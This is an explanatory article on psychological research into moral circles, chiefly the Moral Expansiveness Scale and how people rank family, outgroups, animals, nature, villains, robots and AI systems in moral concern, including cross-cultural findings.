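# Moral circles and where people place robots and AI in them

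## What is a moral circle?

A moral circle is the set of beings and things whose treatment a person or society regards as mattering morally. For example, a person could sort five cards, labeled "my sister", "a stranger in another country", "a chicken", "an old forest" and "a household robot", into four piles. The piles are for those whose welfare the person feels morally obliged to protect, those who deserve moderate concern, those who deserve a little, and those about whom moral concern would be nonsensical. The finished piles roughly show that person's moral circle. People rarely have trouble placing the sister, but they disagree more about the other cards.

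The task is a shortened version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues published in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016). Participants sort 30 entities, from relatives to coral reefs, into four levels of moral concern. The list includes a family member, a foreign citizen, a chicken and an old-growth forest, but no robot. The researchers first included a category of objects, such as rocks, but dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of an object and gave inconsistent answers. That decision seems reasonable for rocks, but it also left no category for machines, so anyone who wants to know where people place robots has to add them to the list.

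### Where the idea comes from

Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the 2nd century, described the social circles that surround each person, with the strongest duties owed to the people nearest the centre. He did not discuss whether the circles grow. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, credit the historian William Lecky with being the first to do so, and with the first modern use of the image of circles.

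In 1869, Lecky argued that moral standards change from age to age but keep moving in the same direction, which he called a "unity of tendency". In his account, people's "benevolent affections" at first take in only the family. They then extend to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affect how people treat animals. Lecky used this idea to explain why people of different periods judge the same practice so differently. For example, Romans watched gladiators kill each other for sport, which later generations found appalling.

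More than a century later, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) opened *The Expanding Circle* with Lecky's passage. He argued that the tendency arises because people who have to justify their conduct to others find it hard to limit their reasoning to their own group. He also argued that the circle should stop widening at the boundary of sentience, which he defined as "the ability to feel, to suffer from anything or to enjoy anything". By this standard, most animals fall inside the circle, trees and mountains fall outside it, and oysters are a doubtful case.

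Singer defended that boundary with a test of imagination. To judge an action fairly, a person imagines being each of those it affects. Imagining being a hunted animal reveals something to weigh, such as fear or pain, but imagining being a tree, Singer wrote, "yields a perfect blank". Leaving out the tree is therefore unlike leaving out a race or a species, because the tree has no interests to ignore. On this view, felling a forest may still be wrong because animals live there and people enjoy it, but it cannot wrong the forest itself. Singer knew that others disagreed, including Albert Schweitzer, who had preached reverence for all life, plants included, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wanted an ethic that covered the land itself. Singer allowed that failing to see their point might only show the limited vision of the time.

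In Singer's account, a being is either in the moral circle or out of it, and similar interests count equally for every being in it. A mouse's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a human's similar interest, although humans also have interests that mice lack, such as an interest in education or in their plans for the future.

### From a boundary to degrees of concern

*Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) traces psychological research on moral circles to Susan Opotow. In 1990, she described the attitudes people hold toward those inside their circle: believing that considerations of fairness apply to them, and being willing to share community resources with them and make sacrifices for their well-being. In experiments from 2009 and 2012, participants marked the boundary by circling the entities they would include or crossing out the ones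 they would exclude. Other psychologists measured how strongly people cared, but only about one kind of target at a time, such as humanity as a whole or the natural world.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much someone cares about an entity. Two people might both circle the chicken, even though one would object to seeing a chicken kicked but eats chicken twice a week, and the other has given up eggs. One person might also circle both the chicken and their sister, but be willing to give the sister a kidney and unwilling to give up lunch for the chicken. Crimston and colleagues, drawing on an earlier paper by David Pizarro and others, argued that moral concern ranges from believing that an entity's needs deserve some limited thought to believing that its rights and well-being override every other consideration.

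They therefore separated breadth, which is how many kinds of entity a person grants any concern, from depth, which is how much concern each kind gets. They call the two together moral expansiveness. The most expansive person possible would grant the highest concern to everything on the list.

The breadth and depth of a moral circle can vary independently. For example, Maria might put the sister and the stranger abroad on the top pile and leave the chicken, the forest and the robot outside. Tom might put only the sister on the top pile but give a little concern to the stranger, the chicken and the forest. Tom's circle is broader, but Maria's is deeper, and the stranger would be much better off depending on her. A scale that adds up the levels can give both people the same total, so we can't tell from a single score which sort of circle a person has.

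Depth is also ambiguous, because a person might care more about one entity than another for different reasons. *Moral circles*, an essay written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, gives three. The person may think that the two differ in how well or badly their lives can go, for example that a cow can suffer more than an ant. The person may think that the same amount of suffering counts for less in one of them. Or the person may be less sure that one of them matters at all, for example if they are certain that human minds matter but only 25% confident that digital minds do. Any of these beliefs could put the household robot on the same low pile. A sorting task alone does not distinguish someone who thinks that robots feel faintly from someone who thinks that they probably feel nothing, though the two would presumably respond to quite different evidence.

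The word "circle" is also a simplification, because it suggests that concern fades evenly with distance from the self. One person may care about every animal now alive but hardly at all about future generations, while another cares about humans in any century but not about animals. Convergence Analysis gives the example of an animal advocate who cares about animals but not criminals, which leaves a hole in the circle. Anthis and Paez prefer to describe a "multidimensional gradient" of concern that ranges from wanting a being to come to harm to caring about it more than about oneself. The term "moral circle" is still useful if readers take it as loosely as "a circle of friends".

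### Patients, agents and minds

Research on moral circles distinguishes moral patients, beings that others can treat rightly or wrongly, from moral agents, beings that can do right or wrong and bear responsibility for it. A healthy adult is both. A baby is only a patient, because a careless babysitter can wrong it but nobody blames it for crying at night. Moral circles concern patients. The distinction matters for machines because people may blame a driverless car for hitting a cyclist without thinking that anyone could wrong the car.

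Whether people see something as a moral patient depends a good deal on the kind of mind they see in it. Psychologists distinguish perceived agency, the ability people see in an entity to plan, act and control itself, from perceived experience, the ability they see in it to feel, for instance, pain or pleasure. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, avoids obstacles and returns to its dock can look as though it has a plan. A hamster that squeals when squeezed seems to feel a good deal, though few people would credit it with much foresight. Perceived experience is more closely tied to being seen as a moral patient, and Crimston and colleagues cite earlier research in which it predicted how much moral standing people granted.

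Sentience is the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. A dog that yelps when someone steps on its tail is sentient if the step hurts. A smoke alarm also makes a noise in response to smoke, but presumably feels nothing. Whether an entity is sentient does not depend on what anyone thinks, whereas perceived experience is an observer's judgment and can be wrong. A cook may see no feeling in a lobster that does feel, for example, or a child may see feeling in a doll. This difference causes much of the difficulty about AI systems, because people can confidently report the experiences they perceive in a machine when nobody has established whether it has any.

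Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as emotions or intentions, to something that is not human. A driver who says the car is sulking is anthropomorphizing it, though usually not meaning it literally. Crimston and colleagues write in their review that people are more willing to extend moral concern to things they see in human terms. Conversely, when someone portrays other people as lacking warmth, emotion or higher thought, listeners become less willing to defend those people against mistreatment.

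An outgroup is made up of people whom someone sees as belonging to a different group from their own. The examples on the Moral Expansiveness Scale are a foreign citizen, a member of the opposing political party and somebody with different religious beliefs. Who counts as outgroup depends on who is judging. Supporters of two rival football clubs are each other's outgroup, and a foreign stranger who is outgroup to one person would presumably receive the highest level of moral concern from their own sister.

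### What people think, what is right and what people do

Writers use the phrase "moral circle" when answering three different questions about robots: where people place them in the circle, where they belong in it, and how people treat actual robots. Using the same phrase for all three makes the questions easy to confuse.

Anthis and Paez separate an attitudinal moral circle, which people report, from a behavioural one, which their choices imply. Their main example is farmed animals in the United States. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans. Yet around 99% of those animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5 to 6% since 1999. This gap is not a reliable measure of hypocrisy, because a person can believe that a chicken feels pain and still think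 that the pain counts for little. Others may think that the pain matters but that farmers or governments are responsible. Anthis and Paez allow that views about personal responsibility may play some part.

A similar gap between attitude and behaviour appears in how people treat other humans. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes asking students whether they would be obliged to wade into a pond to save a drowning child if it meant getting their clothes wet and missing a class. They all say yes, and virtually all agree that it would make no moral difference if the child were far away in another country. Their stated views therefore place the stranger abroad inside their moral circle. Yet Singer observes that many students do not act on these views, though a small donation could save such a child. Voting falls somewhere between attitude and behaviour, because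 a voter expresses an opinion but has more at stake than a survey respondent.

A survey cannot settle what deserves concern, because that is a question for ethics. In the case of the forest card, if most people grant a forest some concern for its own sake, that is a fact about their moral circles, but Singer would still hold that there is nothing in the forest for them to be concerned about. Singer's boundary is a claim about where the line should run, so the finding that people think in degrees does not count against it. Anthis and Paez also believe that the circle ought to include all sentient beings, but they keep this belief out of their definition. On their definition, a community's moral circle has expanded when entities that used to get less than full moral consideration now get more of it, whether or not the change was justified. A person can therefore agree that a circle has grown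 and still think the growth was a mistake.

Distinguishing whom people include in their moral circle from whom they should include is especially useful for robots and AI. People might come to feel obligations toward machines that feel nothing, which would expand their moral circle but would be a mistake on a sentience-based view. They might also exclude machines that can suffer, and broad agreement in a poll would not make that treatment right.

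Psychological research mainly studies what people think deserves concern. The better questionnaires are designed to bring the answers closer to conduct. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, for example, participants who place an entity at the highest level also accept that they are obliged to ensure its welfare and feel personally responsible for how others treat it. Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher scores were also more likely to volunteer, so the answers are somewhat related to behavior, though they are still reports of attitudes.

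## How is the size of a moral circle measured?

Psychologists usually measure moral circles with questionnaires. One is the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES), which Crimston and colleagues tested in six studies. It records the breadth and depth of a person's concern.

### How the Moral Expansiveness Scale works

Participants read a short introduction to the idea of moral circles. They then place each of 30 entities in one of four zones, which carry points:

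- Inner circle (3 points): the entity deserves the "highest level of moral concern and standing". The participant has a moral obligation to ensure its welfare and feels personally responsible for its treatment.
- Outer circle (2 points): the entity deserves moderate concern. The participant still cares how others treat it, but with a much weaker sense of obligation and responsibility.
- Fringes of moral concern (1 point): the entity deserves minimal concern, and the participant has no obligation to it or responsibility for it.
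- Outside the moral boundary (0 points): the entity deserves no concern, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The entities fall into ten categories of three. The table lists them in the original wording of the US version, along with each category's alpha from the first study. Alpha is a reliability figure that measures how closely people's answers to a set of items go together. It is near 0 when the answers are unrelated, and near 1 when someone who rates one item highly almost always rates the others highly too.

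| Category | Entities | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner/spouse | none given |
| In-group | American citizen, somebody from your neighborhood, co-worker | .67 |
| Out-group | foreign citizen, member of opposing political party, somebody with different religious beliefs | .80 |
| Revered | US President, US soldier, charity worker | .61 |
| Stigmatized | homosexual, mentally challenged individual, refugee | .80 |
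| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | .92 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | .89 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | .86 |
| Plants | redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | .87 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | .92 |

There is no figure for family and friends, presumably because almost everybody gave them the top rating, which leaves little variation to analyze. The Australian version replaces the president with the prime minister and the Grand Canyon with Uluru.

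A participant's score is the sum of the points, so it can range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 American adults scored 44 on average, and individual scores ranged from 17 to 84.

A broad circle and a deep one can get the same total score. Suppose Ana places all the family and friends and all the in-group, out-group, revered and stigmatized people in the inner circle, and leaves the villains, animals, plants and places outside. Her 15 entities at 3 points each make 45. Ben places the same 15 people in the outer circle and the other 15 entities on the fringes, which gives 15 × 2 + 15 × 1, also 45. Ana feels personally responsible for how others treat a refugee, but thinks concern for a chimpanzee would be nonsensical. Ben gives some concern to everything on the list, but doesn't give the highest level to anyone, even his family.

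The standard score equals the number of entities that a person places above zero, multiplied by the average points those entities get. Ana and Ben both score 45, Ana from 15 × 3 and Ben from 30 × 1.5. Researchers could tell them apart by reporting both factors, which would show breadth and depth separately.

Adding up the points also treats the steps between zones as equal. Moving three plants from outside to the fringes adds three points to a score, the same as moving one refugee from outside to the inner circle, although only the second move commits the participant to anything.

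### Reliability

Alpha across all 30 items of the MES was .92 in the first study. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* reports the same figure for a sample of 341 undergraduates. Researchers usually want at least .7 or .8, so the MES does well by this standard.

A high alpha does not show that all the items measure one thing, however, because alpha rises with the number of items. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then roughly:

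alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With 30 items and an alpha of .92, the average correlation (*r*) between ratings of any two entities is about .28. The ratings are therefore only loosely related, since 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Ratings of some categories are much more closely correlated than ratings of others. In the first study, people who cared more about plants also tended to care more about the environment (a correlation of .78), but concern for the environment was only weakly correlated with concern for out-groups (.15, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 117). A later factor analysis of moral expansiveness ratings, in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People*, sorted the items into four groups, which together accounted for only about 52% of the variation in answers. A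 low total score therefore doesn't show whether someone cares little about nature or little about foreigners.

Averages also vary between samples. Five of the six samples in the 2016 paper averaged between 44 and 48, but the 119 people in the second study averaged 54, even though most of the other samples were recruited through the same website. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should therefore be careful about using average scores from separate studies to conclude that one population has wider moral circles than another.

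In each study, Crimston and colleagues removed people who gave villains more concern than family or in-group members, assuming they had not engaged with the task. In the first study, they removed nine of 126 people for this reason or for failing attention checks. The rule is a sensible way to catch random clicking, but it could also remove a sincere participant with an unusual moral circle, such as a prison chaplain who feels more responsible for murderers than for co-workers.

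### What the scores predict

If the MES measures concern, people with higher scores should be willing to give up more for others. Crimston and colleagues tested this in five of their studies.

| Study | People analyzed | Outcome | Correlation with MES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119 | Putting humanitarian causes before national interests | .42 |
| 2 | 119 | Putting animals and the environment before national interests | .44 |
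| 2 | 119 | Stated willingness to donate a kidney | .25 |
| 2 | 119 | Stated willingness to give money to animal and environmental charities | .35 |
| 3 | 289 | Stated willingness to die to save others | .25 |
| 4 | 91 | Stated willingness to die to save others | .27 |
| 5 | 87 | Stated willingness to die to save others | .23 |
| 6 | 89 | Writing in support of a chimpanzee's legal rights | .29 |

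For the question about dying, participants imagined that a dictator had decided to wipe out certain groups, but would spare them if someone from the country volunteered to die instead. Participants stated how many members of each group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, or answered that they never would. The eight groups included people from their home town, prisoners, ants and coral reefs. Nobody knows how they would really act in that situation, so the answers are better evidence of which groups people value than of what they would do.

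The researchers also tested whether the MES adds anything to older questionnaires. They predicted each outcome from the older measures, then checked whether adding the MES score improved the prediction. It did every time, though the gains were modest. In the second study, the older measures covered the considerations people use in moral judgments (such as harm, loyalty and purity), how central being moral is to their self-image, and how much they value things like equality and protecting nature. Adding the MES explained a further 8% of the variation in each kind of policy choice, 4% for kidneys and 3% for money. In the third study, which had 17 other predictors, including empathy and identification with all humanity, the MES explained a further 2% for willingness to die.

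In the fourth study, participants also rated how capable each of the 30 entities was of feeling fear and pain. People who gave higher ratings had somewhat higher MES scores (.30), but the ratings did not predict willingness to die for others (.06). The MES therefore seems to measure more than how readily people see minds in other entities.

The wording of the instructions probably does not explain the correlation with willingness to die. In the first three studies, the instructions mentioned personal sacrifice, and willingness to sacrifice was then the outcome. From the fourth study on, the researchers rewrote the instructions to refer to personal responsibility instead, and the correlation hardly changed.

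Only the sixth study measured behavior. In a laboratory, 89 Australian psychology students, most of them women, completed the MES and then had the chance to join a letter-writing campaign for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose lawyers wanted a court to recognize him as a legal person. They received no extra course credit for writing, and the researchers warned them that the campaign could have downsides for humans, such as disrupting animal farming. Each additional point on the MES raised the odds of writing by about 6%, so ten points raised them by nearly 80%. The margin of error was wide, and the true effect could be close to zero. The result is encouraging, but the study measured only one small act, on behalf of a chimpanzee, which is one of the 30 entities on the scale.

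### A shorter version

Placing 30 entities takes time, so Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten. They had 143 people complete the full scale, then kept the entity from each category whose ratings best reflected that category. The short form, the MESx, contains a family member, a citizen of one's own country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity or aid worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree.

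Alpha fell from .94 for the full scale to .84 for the short form in the same sample. The formula for alpha predicts almost exactly this drop when a scale is cut from 30 items to ten, so the remaining items correlate with each other about as well as the full set did.

The researchers then randomly assigned 518 people to complete either version. Both predicted stated willingness to die for others about equally well (correlations of .24 for the full scale and .27 for the short form). The correlation with putting humanitarian causes first was .31 for the full scale and .19 for the short form. Crimston and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on any outcome and concluded that the short form predicts as strongly as the full one. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, and five of the six correlations they compared were lower for the short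 form.

Scores on the short form were also not reliably related to economic conservatism (a correlation of −.08), whereas economic conservatives scored lower on the full MES (−.25). The researchers suggest that removing divisive entities, such as refugees, terrorists and national leaders, may make the short form a cleaner measure. But if conservatives and liberals really do differ in their concern for refugees, a questionnaire that leaves out refugees would miss a real difference in their moral circles.

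When 307 people completed the short form twice, five weeks apart, their two scores had only a moderate correlation (.61). Crimston and colleagues think people's placements may depend partly on context. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, by another research group, reports an alpha for the short form of .76 in one sample and only .58 in another. The short form is probably good enough for comparing large groups, but a change in one person's score over a few weeks means little. Its developers advise against treating it as a direct replacement for the full scale.

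### Yes-or-no tasks and questions about fairness

In the older tasks, where people circle or cross out entities, the instructions can change the size of the moral circle. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) reported three studies in which people who decided which entities to exclude had larger circles than people who decided which to include. A plausible explanation is that people leave doubtful cases unmarked. Someone unsure about a fish would neither circle it nor cross it out, so the fish would be left out of the moral circle in the first task and kept in it in the second.

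The effect carried over to later judgments. Laham reports that people who had decided whom to exclude then rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment. A review by Crimston and colleagues describes a later experiment in which Laham asked people to think of either three or fifteen entities that belong in the circle. Those who thought of only three reported larger circles afterwards, presumably because struggling to think of a fifteenth makes it seem that few things qualify.

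This matters for machines because many people are unsure whether a robot belongs in their moral circle. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) gives sample instructions in which participants select the entities they feel "morally obligated to show concern for". This is the "include" form, which Laham's results suggest would produce the smaller circles. The MES avoids the problem, at least in this form, because participants have to place every entity and cannot leave any in a default position.

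Other questionnaires cover one group at a time. In scope-of-justice questionnaires, which come from Susan Opotow's work, participants rate statements such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to Muslims too". Pauketat lists studies that used them for Jewish people, Roma people and insects. These questionnaires can show how someone thinks about one group in more detail than a single MES placement, but researchers have to repeat all the questions for each group they want to compare.

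Psychologists' measures of moral inclusion don't all measure the same thing. In one questionnaire on Pauketat's list, people say whether another group's values are a threat or an opportunity for "our well-being", but a person can find a group's values threatening and still think that mistreating its members is wrong. The task that Waytz and colleagues used in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019) has a different limitation. People choose one of 16 nested rings, which run from immediate family to all things in existence, so they cannot express concern for animals but not for strangers.

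### Measures that include machines

None of the 30 entities on the MES is a machine. Crimston and colleagues tried a category of objects but dropped it. Its alpha was .54, the lowest they reported for any category, but they kept revered people, whose alpha was only slightly higher at .61. Participants' confusion about rocks was a better reason to drop objects, though a robot that talks might confuse them less.

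Later researchers added machines. Pauketat's list for include-or-exclude studies contains a robot and a whole brain emulation, which is a computer copy of a particular brain. Researchers can also add a robot to the MES, but that raises the maximum score to 93, so the total can't be compared with earlier ones. It makes more sense to report the robot's placement separately.

A graded measure seems especially useful for machines because a yes-or-no task could miss the concern people have for things they exclude from the moral circle. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people routinely exclude AI systems but still express some concern for their welfare and rights.

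The simplest graded measure has two questions. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be to harm an entity and how much it deserves moral concern. Answers to the two questions were closely related (alpha = .88). Because the questions can be asked about any entity, researchers can use them to compare a chatbot with a chicken or a person.

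In the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), a repeated poll of US adults by the Sentience Institute, respondents use a slider to rate how much moral concern they think they should show for each of 11 kinds of robot and AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes the scale as running from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). It has no point for "none", so someone who thinks concern for a cleaning robot is absurd and someone who would give it a little concern could both choose 1. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES), they would choose different zones.

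Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman developed a longer questionnaire specifically for robots, the Perceived Moral Patiency Scale. They define moral patiency as the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration. HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*, an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, lists its 18 statements. There are three for each of six themes:

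- Care, for example that the robot should have its opinions considered
- Fairness, for example that people should treat it as an equal
- Authority, for example that people should respect or obey it
- Loyalty, for example that it should have a devoted protector
- Purity, for example that someone should protect it from violent or lewd media
- Liberty, for example that it should be free from control by others

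The database gives the scale a quality rating of 92% because Banks and Bowman met 12 of its 13 criteria for developing a questionnaire. The one they missed was publishing how strongly every statement related to its theme.

The breadth of the scale is useful because people may think a robot deserves protection but not freedom. However, some statements do not clearly concern moral patients. A hospital visitor might agree that people should obey a robot directing them out of a burning building, without thinking anyone could wrong the robot. A parent might want to keep lewd material away from a toy robot to protect the child who plays with it. The scale is also hard to apply to anything other than robots. It would make little sense to ask whether a chicken "should be programmed to be free", so the results cannot show whether people place robots above or below chickens.

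### Objections to measuring circles this way

The most obvious objection is that people may claim more concern than they act on. Their answers don't seem to be mainly an attempt to look good, however. Among 584 people who completed the short form, scores correlated only .09 with a standard test of the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself. In the letter-writing study, scores were also weakly related to something people did. Neither result rules out that people sincerely overestimate what they would do for others.

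Behaviour alone is not enough to measure a person's moral circle, because people can treat something well without thinking that it matters morally. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that people often avoid harming robots and AI systems that they do not believe are sentient. When asked why, many participants said that harming the AI was "just wrong", that it reflected bad character, or that someone who did it might go on to harm others. A person might also avoid kicking a robot lawnmower because it was expensive. Counting all of these people as having machines in their moral circles would overestimate how many care about the machine itself, so researchers also need to know people's reasons.

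A second difficulty is that the MES doesn't require trade-offs. A participant can put all 30 entities in the inner circle, and one person in the second study scored 87 out of 90. In practice, a town that has money for either a refugee hostel or a wetland has to choose. The policy questions in the same study did force choices of this kind, for example between providing medicines overseas and making sure that America has the best hospitals. MES scores accounted for slightly less than a fifth of the variation in those choices, so they contain some information about how people make trade-offs but are a poor substitute for asking about trade-offs directly.

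Forced choices show which of two things a person puts first, but not how much the person cares about the other. A mother who would save her own child before a stranger's may still think the stranger's child matters enormously. Likewise, if nearly everyone would save a human before a robot, that would not show whether they object to someone smashing the robot for fun. A researcher who wants to measure both priorities and levels of concern should use both kinds of question.

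Answers also depend on what kind of responsibility the question is about. Sunar, Cesur and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?*, tested this in the United States and Türkiye. They used relational models theory, which holds that people organize their relationships in four basic ways, each with different duties: sharing within a community (such as caring for someone), ranking by authority (guiding or obeying them), treating each other as equals (giving them equal treatment), and exchanging in proportion (giving them what they have earned). People reported more responsibility for ensuring equal rights and treatment than for the other duties, even toward people they judged very negatively, such as rapists.

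In an earlier report from this line of research, *Moral Circle Depends on Relational Model* (2023), 596 university students in Turkey, the United States and the Czech Republic rated their responsibility toward 35 targets from 0 to 6. For targets they did not feel close to, the type of duty accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The equal-treatment question again produced higher ratings than most of the others, though not significantly higher than the question about proportion.

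The effect is small enough that the questionnaires are still useful. Sunar and colleagues also found that it did not differ between their two countries, so researchers can still compare countries if they ask the same question in each. This conclusion is provisional, because the 2023 report found some difference between cultures for distant targets.

The finding is a bigger problem for interpreting the MES, because its inner circle combines the highest concern, an obligation to ensure welfare and a feeling of personal responsibility. Someone may believe that a murderer has a right to a fair trial and decent food in prison, but feel no personal duty to look after them. None of the four zones fits that view well. If the person chooses "outside", a researcher could wrongly conclude that they would not mind if guards beat the prisoner. The same could happen with a participant who feels no duty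 to look after a robot but thinks it would be wrong to torment it.

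## In what order do people place humans, animals and nature?

On average, people give the most moral concern to family and friends, less to other humans, even less to animals and nature, and the least to violent criminals. Crimston and colleagues found this order in their first study of the MES, with 117 American adults. Each category has three entities, so its maximum score is 9, and dividing the score by three gives the average for one entity. The standard deviation measures how much participants differed.

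| Category | Average out of 9 | Average per entity (0 to 3) | Standard deviation (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 | 2.97 | 0.40 |
| In-group | 6.40 | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Revered people | 5.39 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Stigmatized people | 5.35 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| Outgroup | 4.52 | 1.51 | 1.92 |
| High-sentience animals | 3.85 | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| Environment | 3.53 | 1.18 | 2.39 |
| Low-sentience animals | 2.64 | 0.88 | 2.30 |
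| Plants | 2.52 | 0.84 | 2.20 |
| Villains | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.77 |

Participants agreed almost completely about family and friends. They differed most about natural places and animals such as dolphins. Some people gave plants such as rose bushes no concern at all and others gave them a good deal, so the average of 0.84 per plant does not mean that everyone put them on the fringes.

Some neighboring categories are practically tied. Revered people, such as soldiers and charity workers, scored only 0.04 points more than stigmatized people, such as refugees. A rough calculation from the study's averages, standard deviations and correlations suggests that this gap could easily be due to chance. The same goes for the gap between high-sentience animals and the environment, and the one between low-sentience animals and plants. The other six gaps are too large for that. It is therefore safer to think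 of the order as having seven levels:

1. Family and friends
2. In-group
3. Revered and stigmatized people
4. Outgroup
5. High-sentience animals and the environment
6. Low-sentience animals and plants
7. Villains

### Why a forest can outrank a chicken

The order partly reflects how much people think each entity can feel. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) covers 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, an entity's moral standing was most strongly related to how much sentience people attributed to it. This is consistent with people placing chimpanzees above bees.

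However, perceived sentience does not explain why a coral reef, an old-growth forest and the Grand Canyon averaged 1.18 points each, while a chicken, a fish and a bee averaged 0.88. Presumably few participants thought that the Grand Canyon could feel anything. One possible reason is that the questionnaire compares a single chicken with an entire forest. A forest shelters many animals, and an old forest takes longer than a human lifetime to replace, so even someone who cared only about sentient beings could sensibly rate it higher. Others may value wild places for their own sake, and the scale doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

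### Why murderers rank below plants

On average, plants received more than twice as much moral concern as villains, even though villains can suffer and plants presumably can't. Crimston and colleagues' explanation is that humans generally receive the most concern unless they have done something to forfeit it.

The answers fit that explanation. People who showed more concern for outgroups also tended to show more for villains (a correlation of .42), but concern for villains was unrelated to concern for plants (.02). Participants seem to have judged murderers as people who had lost their standing, rather than as a lower form of life than an apple tree.

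In the four studies in *Cruel nature*, people gave less moral standing to animals they saw as having a harmful disposition. This effect was independent of how intelligent the animals seemed and how capable of pain or pleasure. It depended on the disposition itself, not on the animal's ability to act on it, and mainly reflected concern for human welfare. The studies did not test murderers, but if people judge humans the same way, a murderer would still rank low after decades in a locked cell, when no longer able to hurt anyone. A plant would not lose standing this way, because it has no wish to harm anyone.

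Excluding people who rated villains above family or in-group members lowered the villains' average slightly, but it does not explain why villains ranked below plants. Even if all nine people excluded from the first study had given villains the maximum 9 points and plants 0, villains would have averaged about 1.7 and plants 2.3.

### How far cultures share the order

Most of the early evidence for this order came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Işıl Ayça Akkuş, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues tested it more widely in a 2026 paper in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team analyzed answers that 6,561 university students gave to the MES in 2018 and 2019. The students belonged to 41 cultural groups in Asia, Africa, Europe, Oceania and the Americas. Some countries contributed more than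 one group. Canada, for example, contributed English speakers and French speakers.

In a summary of the preprint, Jaeger (2025) writes that 11 of 13 adjacent rankings in this order, such as family above in-group, reappeared in the average group. Ten categories ranked one by one would form only nine adjacent pairs, so the researchers presumably let near-ties share a level and compared each category with every category one level down. That gives exactly 13 pairs for the seven levels above.

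The clearest exception was that only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreigners and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Chance is unlikely to explain the other 20. The groups averaged 160 students, and the gap in the first American study was about one point out of nine. If that gap existed everywhere, and students varied about as much as the Americans did, a group of 160 would almost always show it. The size of the gap must therefore differ between cultures.

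The reason the order differs between cultures is less clear. Jaeger reports that the closer a group was to the United States culturally, the more its order resembled the American one, so ranking outgroups above nature may be partly a feature of American and similar cultures. Jaeger also found that cultures differed most when comparing the environment with particular animals. Both findings involve the environment, so perhaps people in different cultures agree fairly well about humans and dolphins but think of a forest in different ways. They may also picture the outgroup differently, because "member of opposing political party" could mean a mildly annoying neighbor in one country and a threat to one's family in another.

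Groups can agree on the order and still have moral circles of different sizes. Two groups can both rank family above forests while one gives forests far more concern, and Kirkland et al. (2022) used the same data to study those differences in size. The participants were all students, with an average age of 21.6, and about 63% were women. Students in different countries may be more alike than their grandparents are, so the study could overstate how much whole societies agree.

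### People who value nature above outgroups

People within one country also disagree about whether outgroups come before nature. Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos studied this in American adults in 2021. According to Dolan, most participants put distant or marginalized humans above animals and ecosystems, but roughly a third did the reverse.

The first MES study suggests a similar share. Its participants gave outgroups about one point more than the environment on average, but this difference varied so much between participants that around three in ten probably gave the environment more, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. An order based on averages can therefore be wrong for a large minority of participants.

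Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, looked for the same division in other countries. They analyzed 42 student samples (7,443 people) and nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey (640,178 people). At least 25% valued nature over humans, about 35% valued humans over nature, and up to 40% put neither clearly first. Crimston and Brock Bastian worked on both this analysis and the 41-group study, and the student samples may overlap, so the two studies are not fully independent. The national surveys are a more useful check because their respondents were not all students.

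People in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance were more likely to put nature first. This complicates the idea that people in rich Western countries put humans first, although people in the United States, which is highly developed, do rank outgroups above nature on average. National characteristics explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned, so a person's country is a poor guide to whether they would rank nature above outgroups.

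People who put nature first may still care about humans. Suppose Lena gives a foreign citizen 2 points and a coral reef 3, Karl gives the foreigner 0 and the reef 1, and Omar gives the foreigner 1 and the reef 0. Lena and Karl both rank the reef higher, but Lena gives the foreigner more concern than Omar, who puts humans first. A study that recorded only which came first would group Lena with Karl.

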